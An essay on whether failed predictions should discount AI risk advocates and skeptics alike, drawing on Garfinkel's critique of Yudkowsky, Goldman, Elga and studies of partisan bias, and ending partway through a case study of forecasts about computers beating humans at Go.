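# Judging AI risk skeptics and advocates by the same track-record standard

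## What track-record discounting is and why it is asked of both sides

Track-record discounting means giving a person's current judgment less weight because their earlier predictions failed. Readers of financial and political commentary do it routinely. It is also common in the dispute over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. AI risk advocates argue that the chance is substantial. Risk skeptics think the chance is very small or the case for it is weak, and they often tell the public to trust advocates less because advocates have been wrong before. But skeptics have also been wrong about what AI would learn to do and when. This raises the question of whether discounting lowers both sides' credibility equally, and whether fairness requires that it should.

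### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) applies the discount openly, and with more care than most, to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky did more than anyone, except perhaps the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to develop and spread the worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals diverge from what people want. By 2022 he put the chance that such AI kills everyone at virtually 100 percent. Garfinkel argues only that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate for existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low-to-mid single digits of percent, which he calls extremely high. He also notes that Yudkowsky does not ask anyone for deference.

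Two of the predictions Garfinkel collects were for dates that have now passed. In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology (machinery able to place matter atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain and hoped that superintelligent AI would arrive first. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team built no such AI in that period.

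Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote the nanotechnology essay, and Garfinkel concedes that it may be unfair to bring it up. He includes it because he thinks the belief closely resembles Yudkowsky's present belief about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky had thought a good deal about an emerging technology and was much more confident than most people that it would soon bring doom.

Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement, with little computing power, writing an AI that rewrites itself and sets off an intelligence explosion. Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's position better (though Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that Garfinkel now regards as a clear dead end). The outcome is not yet known, so Garfinkel says only that the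 prediction seems very likely to fail. He also faults Yudkowsky for treating the risk arguments of the early 2010s as close to decisive, and for relying on "coherence arguments", which try to derive the behavior of advanced AI from a theorem about rational choice. As Garfinkel points out, whether these were errors depends on whether one accepts the criticisms of the arguments. Only the two dated misses are resolved predictions that can be graded without first settling the wider dispute.

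Garfinkel titles his list "some cherry-picked examples". He says that a fuller survey would surely leave a better impression of Yudkowsky, and that he thinks picking examples this way is normally bad practice. He defends it here by arguing that Yudkowsky is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. That may justify the list as a corrective, but readers can't calculate a hit rate from it because it doesn't show what share of Yudkowsky's predictions were misses.

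### The argument in steps

Stripped of its particulars, the argument runs as follows.

1. The person's past errors show that the person is an unreliable forecaster.
2. That unreliability carries over to the person's judgment about AI risk.
3. So the person's judgment about AI risk deserves less weight than it would otherwise get.

Track-record discounting affects how much weight to give someone's word, but it provides no evidence about AI itself. A reader who stops trusting Yudkowsky should return to the estimate they would hold without him, and has no new reason to think AI is safe. Garfinkel doesn't treat the discount as evidence of safety, but many people who borrow the argument do.

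A forecaster can be unreliable by getting things wrong or by being much too sure of them, and Garfinkel's complaint is mainly about overconfidence. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied in a comment on the post that readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give the corrected worldview considerable weight, because a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground. Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker doesn't necessarily have probabilities worth adopting, and that it makes a practical difference whether the risk is 5 percent or 99 percent. Both men accept some discount, but they disagree about whether to apply it only to Yudkowsky's probabilities or also to how far readers should trust him as a guide.

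Garfinkel argues that past errors bear on present risk estimates because the forecasts are similar, and a forecast of doom from nanotechnology does resemble a forecast of doom from AI. Using a failed forecast about something else to discount a present risk estimate would need a separate argument.

### Why a layperson may judge the speaker

Specialists do well to judge the arguments and ignore who is making them. Alvin Goldman (2001) explains in *Experts* why this approach fails for nearly everyone else. In what he calls the novice/2-expert problem, a layperson hears two putative experts contradict each other and lacks the knowledge to check either. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the arguments the two present, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past track records. He says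 that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence.

Grading an expert's past answers seems to require knowing the right answers, which a novice doesn't. Goldman solves this problem by observing that laypeople can often check a statement later even if they can't judge it now. In his example, hardly anyone living in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly predicts such events correctly, a novice can infer that the person has special knowledge without acquiring that knowledge. A novice can judge a mechanic the same way, by whether the repairs keep working.

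Readers with no training in physics or computer science can check dated predictions about technology once the date has passed, so they can mark the nanotechnology forecast as a miss. They can only partly check the claim that advanced AI will cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true.

Goldman is mostly concerned with success, and his reasoning applies less strongly to failure. He argues that a correct answer is impressive because many questions put to experts have innumerable possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely. But when the right answer is hard to find, a wrong one is weaker evidence against expertise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert answers a hard question correctly 30 times in 100 and a pretender once in 100. A correct answer multiplies the odds that the speaker is an expert by 30, while a wrong one multiplies them by 0.70/0.99,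 or about 0.7. On an easy yes-or-no question that experts get right 80 percent of the time and guessers 50 percent, a correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.6 and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.4. Missing the exact year in which a technology arrives is therefore fairly weak evidence against a forecaster. Missing a fifteen-year window is stronger evidence, and being highly confident in a narrow guess that turns out wrong is stronger still.

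Goldman does not expect track records to help often, because novices will only occasionally know the records of the people disagreeing in front of them. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. The public faces a similar difficulty in the AI debate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of it within a decade above 10 percent. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* presents a skeptic's objection to the coverage that followed, which mostly assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. In Goldman's terms, the public was relying on credentials. Asking for track records is better, provided that skeptics are asked for theirs as well.

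### The argument in one-sided use

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Fortune (2025) reported that he argued, among other things, that the ultimate doomer prediction, of AI spiraling into uncontrollable superintelligent dominance, had not come true. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said that the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do whatever people can) had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". MIT Technology Review quoted both men in a feature in late 2025, and the feature's author reprinted its opening in Obsolete as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

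The main failure by then was the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had disappointed many users that August after a great deal of advance publicity, some of it from the company's own chief executive. But a disappointing model does not resolve a forecast that AGI will arrive within several years, and 2025 was too early to say that the scenario titled "AI 2027" had missed its date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell added, in the same feature, that the case for concern "isn't about imminence." Krishnan could point to a revision, since most of the advocates interviewed said that their expected dates for dangerous systems had moved slightly later over the year.

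That verdict looks weaker now. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, a November 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, cites an estimate by the research firm METR that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier. In response, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its own timeline forward by five months. This shows that the question was still open in 2025, though it doesn't show that AGI is imminent.

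Versions of the argument still kept appearing. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes a scholarly case against "AI 2027" and against Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the grounds that predicted disasters have not happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares the fear of AI to earlier fears of nuclear war, overpopulation and resource depletion, each of which was supposed to end civilization. Palladium's argument is different because it counts other people's failed predictions against the people now warning about AI. That affects how much to believe predictions of doom in general, but it gives no reason to trust a particular advocate less than a particular skeptic. Palladium fairly grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs to be evaluated separately.

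### Same rule or same discount

The same argument can be made against skeptics. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Scott Alexander cites passages from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which, on his reading, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that AI would get much better than it already was. Better models followed each time. Alexander concludes that people should by default expect the next generation to improve on the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop at any particular level. He too relies on a few passages he selected himself.

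Taken together, Garfinkel's list and Alexander's suggest that anyone who marks Yudkowsky down for 2010 should be ready to mark Pinker down for 2022. People who ask for this symmetry may mean that everyone should face the same rule, so that a critic collects, grades and discounts predictions in the same way whoever made them. They may instead mean that everyone should receive the same discount, so that advocates and skeptics lose the same amount of credibility.

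Applying the same rule to two forecasters will not generally give them the same discount. Suppose both give probabilities for the same ten events, five of which happen. One says 90 percent every time and the other says 60 percent. A standard way to grade them is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and averages the squares over the questions. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster has five gaps of 0.1 and five of 0.9, for a score of 0.41. The second has five of 0.4 and five of 0.6, for a score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50 percent every time. Both were on the wrong side of 50 percent five times, but the first forecaster rightly gets a much larger discount. A grader could give them equal discounts only by bending the rule in favor of the one who did worse.

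So symmetry can only mean applying the same rule to skeptics and advocates. The size of each side's discount depends on its record, and it would be a slight coincidence if the two came out equal.

Pointing out that "they were wrong too" does not excuse a failed prediction. Transformative nanotechnology did not arrive by 2010, regardless of what Pinker wrote about language models. The retort can fairly be used to show that a critic applies the discount only to opponents, in which case the critic must either extend it or drop it. It can also bear on how much a miss reveals, because if nearly everyone got a question wrong, the question was hard, and failing it says little about any one person. This reduces the discount for every forecaster who faced the question, including skeptics. When both parties to a disagreement have lost about the same amount of trust, their records no longer help a novice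 choose between them, and the novice must rely on the rest of Goldman's list.

### Which skeptics, and skeptical of what

A track-record discount applies to the person who made the predictions, not to all skeptics or all advocates. Garfinkel stresses that many experts besides Yudkowsky are very concerned about AI risk, and they did not make Yudkowsky's two clear misses. Skeptics also differ in what they doubt. Capability skeptics doubt that AI will reach a given ability, or reach it soon. Other skeptics doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. A person can hold either doubt without the other, and a failed prediction about one can mean quite different things for the other.

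The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI capabilities but wants more safety work. He blames advocates for overselling language models and so enriching the companies they hoped to slow down, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026). He quotes with approval the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the doomers' predictions have been "nearly without exception, wrong", which is a strong form of the one-sided argument. Yet he also says that society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even ten or twenty years would not be a lot of time. If his doubts about language models are wrong, less time is available, and by his own reasoning the case for safety work gets stronger.

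Pinker is skeptical about both AI's capabilities and its risks, and for him the two doubts are connected. As Alexander quotes him, he thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and he uses this to argue against a superintelligence that could overpower humanity. A failed prediction about capability therefore weakens one of his arguments about risk, though he has others. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is also skeptical about both. He expects large language models to fall short of human-level intelligence, and he dismisses the extinction scenario.

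Some people expect very powerful AI but reject the argument for doom. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are the founders of Mechanize, a company whose stated long-term goal is to enable "the automation of all valuable work in the economy". They are optimists in that they expect large benefits and think catastrophe unlikely. Failed predictions that AI would stall don't count against them, because they did not expect it to stall. They argue that developers have made language models steadily more controllable by deploying them and patching the problems they observe, and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a theory that explains events only after the fact.

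This last charge is hard to reconcile with the one from the White House, because a theory of doom that makes no testable predictions has no failed predictions to discount. Both complaints can be right only if they concern different claims. Perhaps they do, since advocates' dates for AGI are testable, while their account of what a superintelligence would want is much harder to test in advance. But then failed predictions about dates are not direct evidence about that account, and a critic who makes both complaints needs to specify which claims each one covers.

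The essay also prompted a similar demand for symmetry about motives, another item on Goldman's list. One commenter could not accept that people whose business is to speed up automation were making the argument in good faith. Another replied that this reasoning "cuts both ways", since MIRI pays Yudkowsky and Soares, and its donations would presumably dry up if they announced that the risk was low.

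## Collecting predictions without choosing them by outcome

Treating both sides alike starts with how evaluators choose which predictions to grade. In reflections he added after the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen his examples. A few years earlier, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the AI risk community, and he came away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realized. When he decided to write about it, he picked the examples that immediately came to mind. He meant to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. Then he realized that his sample was quite possibly biased, and that with more thought he might want to add examples that reflected better on Yudkowsky. He didn't want to spend the time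 on a thorough accounting, so he dropped that argument and called the examples cherry-picked.

Garfinkel now considers it a significant oversight that he left this history out of the post, because readers need it to judge how representative the examples are. Many lists of failed predictions probably come about in a similar way, when someone notices a few errors, remembers others like them, and publishes them with less candor than Garfinkel about how they were chosen.

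### A procedure

A fairer method takes longer. It has five steps.

1. Name the people before looking at how their predictions turned out.
2. Decide which sources to search and which years to cover.
3. Copy out every checkable prediction in those sources.
4. Record hits as carefully as misses.
5. Ask someone from each side to check the list.

A collector should choose the people before gathering their predictions. Starting with the names everyone remembers selects by outcome, because fame depends partly on how predictions turned out. Writers return to a spectacular error for decades, and someone whose unlikely prediction came true may be famous only for that. It is better to use a rule that depends only on what people knew at the time, such as including everyone whom three chosen newspapers quoted about AI in 2015. The rule should be broad enough to include both skeptics and advocates.

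The choice of years alone can decide the result. Both of the dated misses on Garfinkel's list come from before 2003, a period whose work Yudkowsky has disavowed, so a survey that starts in 1996 will include them and one that starts in 2003 will not. Either date is defensible, because older predictions are easier to grade now that more of their deadlines have passed, while newer ones are better evidence of how the person thinks now. But it isn't fair to search one person's writing back to adolescence and another's only from their first professorship.

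A prediction is checkable if people on both sides could agree on whether it came true, and if it has a date or date range. "Machines will never understand language" isn't checkable unless the speaker also explained what would count as understanding. The collector should still count the uncheckable statements. If only three of someone's 200 forecasts are checkable, readers should know that when they judge a record with no misses.

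Hits and misses have to meet the same standard. A critic may reasonably count only dated forecasts with probabilities as hits, but then can't count loose remarks from old essays as misses.

An ally and an opponent of the forecaster can each help by checking the list, because the ally will remember successful predictions that the collector missed and the opponent will remember failed ones. If they can't agree on whether a sentence was a prediction, the collector can mark it as disputed and report the results with and without it.

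### Why a list of misses proves little

Suppose one forecaster makes 100 predictions and gets 80 percent of them right, while another makes 10 and gets half of them right. The first has 20 misses and the second has 5, so an opponent looking for failures will find four times as many from the more accurate forecaster. If the opponent publishes only the five worst misses of each, the two will look equally bad.

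Lists of hits also mislead. The frequent forecaster has 80 hits to the other's 5, which is 16 times as many, but is only 1.6 times as accurate. If Yudkowsky draws attention to his successes, as Garfinkel complained, that's a fair reason to publish some of his failures. But selected hits and selected misses don't make a complete record, because both lists leave out the predictions that nobody thought worth mentioning. Even a hit rate based on every prediction can overstate the skill of someone who chose easy questions, a problem that goes away only when everyone answers the same questions.

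Richard Ngo's reply to Garfinkel concerns exposure, the number of a person's predictions that events could by now have proved wrong. Ngo argued that if nobody could write a post like Garfinkel's about another thinker, it is almost always because that thinker has no record of making big claims. He thought most people could not have made the early claims about AI risk, because they lacked the insights behind them. He added that hindsight makes it hard to appreciate how many foolish things other people would have said in Yudkowsky's position.

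He also worried that this kind of scrutiny rewards people who say little, and people who report the opinion they hold after adjusting toward everyone else's rather than the one their own reasoning supports. Readers who defer to whoever looks best by this test may be deferring to people who were themselves deferring to others.

Garfinkel used the covid pandemic to illustrate his answer that originality doesn't make someone's probabilities reliable. He pointed out that the first person to take seriously the idea that the virus leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it did. He would defer to pioneers somewhat more than to other people, all else being equal. But pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some may be early only because they are too confident. People who dismiss an idea at first and later accept it have given some evidence of an open mind,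 which pioneers have had less opportunity to do.

Ngo is right that a simple count of misses partly measures how much a person has said. That is a good reason not to compare totals. It is a much weaker objection to comparing hit rates, or how confident people were when they were wrong, because people don't automatically score better on these measures by saying less. Someone who has made no checkable predictions has no record, rather than a clean one, and readers should trust them about as much as anyone else with the same expertise.

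This doesn't undermine Garfinkel's main complaint, which is about Yudkowsky's confidence more than the number of his errors. Garfinkel also considered the objection that someone could compile an equally damning list for any public intellectual. He didn't accept it, replying that very few people around the age of twenty conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and found an organization to deal with it. That is a reasonable answer about nanotechnology, but testing the objection for the list as a whole would require choosing other public intellectuals in advance and searching their writings just as hard.

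### Predictions that take a century to fail

Exposure also depends on how far ahead people predict. Suppose an enthusiast predicts in 1997 that an event will happen within five years, and repeats the prediction every five years. A doubter says once, in 1997, that the event is a century away. The event happens in 2016.

In 2015, the enthusiast has missed three deadlines (2002, 2007 and 2012) and has one prediction still open, while the doubter has no misses. Anyone comparing their records that year would trust the doubter. A year later, the enthusiast's latest prediction has come true and the doubter has proved wrong by about 81 years. The enthusiast's worst error, on the prediction made in 1997, was 14 years.

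Which forecaster did better depends on the measure. By saying that the event was a century away, the doubter implied that it would not happen by any of the enthusiast's four deadlines, which was correct for 2002, 2007 and 2012 but wrong for the last. The enthusiast came much closer to the actual date. Someone deciding in 1997 whether to prepare immediately would have done better to listen to the doubter, but someone who took the doubter's word and stopped paying attention would have been surprised in 2016.

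A collector should therefore record what a forecast clearly implies as well as what the person said outright. Otherwise the doubter gets no credit for three correct answers and, until 2016, no scrutiny for a very large mistake. The collector should also group the enthusiast's four announcements together because they all express the same belief. Three misses among them are weaker evidence of unreliability than three misses on unrelated questions.

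This asymmetry protects anyone who predicts far ahead. An advocate who warns of a catastrophe by 2100 is as safe from refutation today as a skeptic who says that human-level AI is a century off. A claim that machines will never do something is an extreme case, because events can refute it at any time but never confirm it. People who expect something dramatic soon, including optimists as well as advocates, see their predictions fail first. A comparison made too early will therefore include their errors but miss those of people who expected nothing dramatic for a long time.

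### How partisanship affects the choosing

Partisan selection means choosing which people or predictions to count by whether they embarrass the other side. People can do this without intending to. The best-known evidence is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates with strong views on capital punishment, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it did and the other that it didn't. The students saw the results first, then descriptions of the methods and criticisms of them.

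Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same evidence, including one study that found a deterrent effect and one that didn't, and rated how well the researchers had done each study on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents rated both below zero but were harsher on the one they disagreed with, giving the study that found deterrence −2.1 and the other −0.3. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favor of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

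The finding about biased ratings has held up better than the finding that people moved apart. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got very similar results, but they point out that the original study had no control group. When they randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved toward the side the evidence favored. Kuhn and Lao (1996) had already concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often.

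The biased ratings matter most for someone collecting predictions, who constantly has to decide whether an ambiguous sentence was a prediction and whether it failed, and will probably be stricter with opponents. The students' reactions suggest that this bias may enter after people first see the results. Both groups moved in the direction of each result when they had seen only the results, and they split once they also had the methods and criticisms. That would be a reason to write down just the prediction and outcome before discussing what the forecaster meant. The evidence for this is weak, though, because Guess and Coppock's participants didn't show the same pattern.

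The students in these experiments read what the researchers gave them, whereas a collector decides where to look. Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* describes two experiments, on affirmative action and gun control, that came closer to that situation. When people could choose whose arguments to read, they sought out the side they already agreed with. They also argued against opposing points and uncritically accepted ones they liked. A skeptic who learns about AI risk advocates mainly from other skeptics will see many failed predictions by advocates and few by skeptics, even without intending to be unfair.

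Partisanship can also affect who gets onto the list of experts. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, showed about 1,500 American adults the credentials of an invented scientist and asked whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. His credentials were always excellent, but the researchers varied what he believed. When he considered global warming a serious danger, 88 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as an expert, compared with 23 percent of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When he played down the danger, the second group was more willing to accept him than the first. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a study in *Political Psychology*, treats such effects on how people judge experts as well established.

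A collector who tries to name "the leading experts on each side" is open to the same bias. Advocates and skeptics may each remember the most careless or excitable people on the other side, because people seem less like experts when they disagree with us. Choosing names by a fixed rule leaves less room for this bias.

None of these experiments asked people to judge predictions about AI. Capital punishment, gun control and climate change were already political issues, and people may be less partisan about a newer dispute that lines up less closely with political parties. The experiments do show people on both sides favoring their own side, but they give no reason to think that advocates are more or less biased about AI than skeptics are.

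Forecasters can be just as partial when they judge themselves. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Experts whose forecasts failed often found reasons not to change their minds. Some argued that the event had almost happened, or that only the timing was off. Others blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen, or said they had made the right mistake, since it was better to overestimate a threat than underestimate it.

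These excuses are easy to find in arguments about AI. An advocate whose date for AGI has passed may say that AGI is merely late, and a skeptic may say that progress would have stalled if companies had not spent so much. Tetlock's evidence doesn't make these excuses false. In 2012, the enthusiast in the invented example would have been right to say that only the timing was off. But anyone who accepts that excuse from an ally has to accept it from an opponent too, and it is safest to decide which excuses to accept before seeing who needs them.

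### Grading opponents by one's own beliefs

The procedure leaves out claims that count as errors only if one side of the dispute is right. The philosopher Adam Elga gives a reason for this in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), although he was not writing about track records in public debates. He imagines two friends who watch a long series of horse races and independently judge which horse won each one. At the start, each thinks the other is an equally good judge. They then compare notes without being told the official results.

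Suppose two people disagree repeatedly, and each time the first is 70 percent confident of being right. After 20 disagreements, if the errors are independent, the first person should be about 95 percent sure of having been right more often than the second, and this confidence keeps growing with further disagreements. Yet the first person has learned only that the two of them disagree. Elga calls it absurd to conclude from this that the first person is the better judge, and he compares it to checking the reliability of one's eyesight by looking again. Philosophers call such reasoning bootstrapping.

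Garfinkel's example about coherence arguments can lead to circular reasoning, because it counts as an error only if the critics of those arguments are right. A reader who sides with the critics can record an error, trust Yudkowsky less because of it, and then feel more confident in siding with the critics. A risk advocate reasons the same way by counting Pinker's arguments against superintelligence as mistakes and then citing those mistakes to show that he is unreliable on the subject. Garfinkel himself became less sure of his example after two commenters suggested a more favorable interpretation of what Yudkowsky had meant, and he wrote that further reflection might lead him to remove it.

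Elga does allow some judgments of this kind. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she has grounds to expect Beth to be the one who is wrong, and Elga thinks she may rely on them. Otherwise, his view would seem to require people to suspend judgment on almost every controversial subject.

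Disputes about AI look more like Ann and Beth's than like the horse races, because people's views on coherence arguments tend to go along with their views on how fast AI could improve and how controllable it would be. By Elga's reasoning, Garfinkel may be entitled to trust Yudkowsky less because he thinks Yudkowsky has made mistakes on related questions.

But this does not help anyone else, because Beth can mark Ann down by the same method. Both could honestly publish a record of the other's errors, but the two records would only repeat the original disagreement. A reader with no opinion about souls, or about coherence arguments, would learn nothing from either. To be useful to such a reader, a track record has to rely on outcomes that both sides accept, as the two friends would accept the official race results.

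Philosophers still dispute Elga's broader position that people should give an equally reliable judge's opinion as much weight as their own. Brian Weatherson observes that this is itself a philosophical position on which philosophers disagree. Elga later conceded, in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), that views like his can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself, and he made an exception for that case. Some of his opponents hold that whoever assessed the evidence correctly is entitled to keep their view. Even if they are right, a novice can't tell which of two confident experts assessed it correctly, so the collector still has to leave out the disputed examples.

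### Who appears on a public list

One public website lists 34 predictions about AI, starting with a 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Its compiler grades 20 of them as wrong, none as right, and the other 14 as still open. This looks like a terrible record for people who make predictions about AI.

The list includes only people who expected AI to become more capable or more important. It has no failed predictions by capability skeptics, who predicted that AI would fail to do something, so it can't show whether they did any better. It also leaves out successful predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is listed for expecting computers to pass the Turing test routinely by 2019, but not for predicting in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 2000. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

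Many of the people on the list are not AI risk advocates. Two of the 20 closed predictions are Yudkowsky's, and several more come from people who have at some point warned that AI could bring the human era to an end, including the novelist Vernor Vinge, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton. But Hinton's entry is a 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, made long before he became known for warning about extinction. Most of the rest come from researchers, executives and investors who were enthusiastic about what they were building or funding. The list is decent evidence that enthusiasts have often set their dates too early, but using it to discredit advocates blames them for other people's mistakes.

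Some of the entries would fail the third step of the procedure. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg described better-than-human perception and general cognition as one of his company's goals for the next five to ten years, and the compiler grades this goal as a failed prediction. Sam Altman said in 2023 that jobs were definitely going to go away. The compiler closed that entry in 2026 after Altman admitted that he had expected more entry-level office jobs to disappear by then. His admission belongs in his record, but the original remark had no deadline.

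Predictions collected from several camps can still be chosen by outcome. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) makes fun of the scenario "AI 2027", Gary Marcus, Zuckerberg, the founders of Mechanize and the publication's own editor, Shakeel Hashim. On June 30, 2025, Hashim wrote that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight. The next day, Reuters reported that the Senate had struck a ban on AI regulation from a spending bill. But most of the 13 items are quarrels or odd remarks rather than resolved predictions. Transformer chose them for being bad or funny, so readers can't work out anyone's hit rate from them.

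## Checking a famous example, computers and Go

The public list described above leaves out everyone who expected too little of AI. The best-known error of that kind concerns Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In 1997 an astrophysicist told a newspaper that it might take a century for a computer to beat people at Go, and in 2016 a computer beat one of the world's best players. The prediction is easy to grade because nobody disputes the outcome, but it is harder to say whose record it belongs on.

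### The predictions in date order

Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It looked ahead through an enormous number of moves and scored the resulting positions with fairly simple formulas, which gave a queen nine points and a pawn one. That July, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why the same approach would fail at Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 200, so looking four moves ahead means considering 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Go positions were also hard to score, because one stone can decide whether a large group survives and nobody had a formula for that.

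Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, told the reporter that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and "maybe even longer." David Fotland, a computer engineer who had written one of the strongest Go programs, The Many Faces of Go, gave no date. He called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and thought a program would have to "play smart like a person." He was right about brute force, since the programs that eventually succeeded did not search exhaustively, but it is debatable whether they play like a person.

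Others were more hopeful. The same year, Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts when a program would reach shodan, a strong amateur level, and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about shodan level, thought the guesses were too optimistic and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook took the bet for $1,000. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), Tromp beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010 and won the bet. In January 2012, about a year after the bet's deadline, he lost 3–1 to a newer program, Zen.

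Zen relied on Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that had transformed computer Go since about 2006. The program plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and favors the moves that most often lead to a win, so it doesn't need a formula for who is ahead. Between 2009 and 2012, Zen rose from 1-dan to 5-dan on an online server (dan are the ranks of strong players). In IEEE Spectrum's 2014 article *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who had built game-playing programs for decades, found it plausible that a computer would soon beat the grandmasters. Ten years earlier, he had not expected that to happen in his lifetime.

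Rémi Coulom, who designed the leading program Crazy Stone, made the most quoted guess of that year. For the Wired article *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered. "But I do not like to make predictions." Levinovitz thought the caveat wise, since Deep Blue's chief engineer, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, had given a similar estimate in 2007. Levinovitz warned that another ten years might prove too optimistic. Hsu's estimate turned out to be about right, but he was wrong to doubt that Monte Carlo techniques would play a significant role.

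### What AlphaGo did

AlphaGo, a program built by Google-owned DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, settled the matter. It combined Monte Carlo search with two kinds of neural network, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained it on records of human games and then had it play against itself.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in all five formal games, although Fan won two of five informal games with less time per move. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo* the following January, and leading professionals still expected the human player to win the next match. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, predicted that Lee Sedol would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to Asia Pacific Memo. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016.

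The table compares the dated forecasts with that match, including several that the rest of this section explains.

| Forecaster | Made in | Expected date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | at least 81 years too late |
| David Levy | 1990s onward | about 2035 | about 19 years too late |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | about 2017 | about 1 year too late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year too early |
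| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | about 8 years too late |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | about 2024 | about 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | by 2020 | correct |

Hut expected a wait of 100 years and it took less than 19, while Coulom expected 10 and it took less than two. Hut's error was ten times Coulom's in years, but both overestimated the wait by a factor of slightly more than five. Coulom knew the programs about as well as anyone alive, yet his forecast was proportionally no more accurate than that of Hut, an astrophysicist for whom Go was a hobby.

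### Whose miss it was

Hut's prediction belongs on his record. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," he told the same reporter in 2016, in a follow-up that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The reporter described the hundred-year estimate as "the prevailing wisdom" of 1997. But Hut did not work on AI, and Tromp thought the enthusiasts who answered Cook that year were too optimistic.

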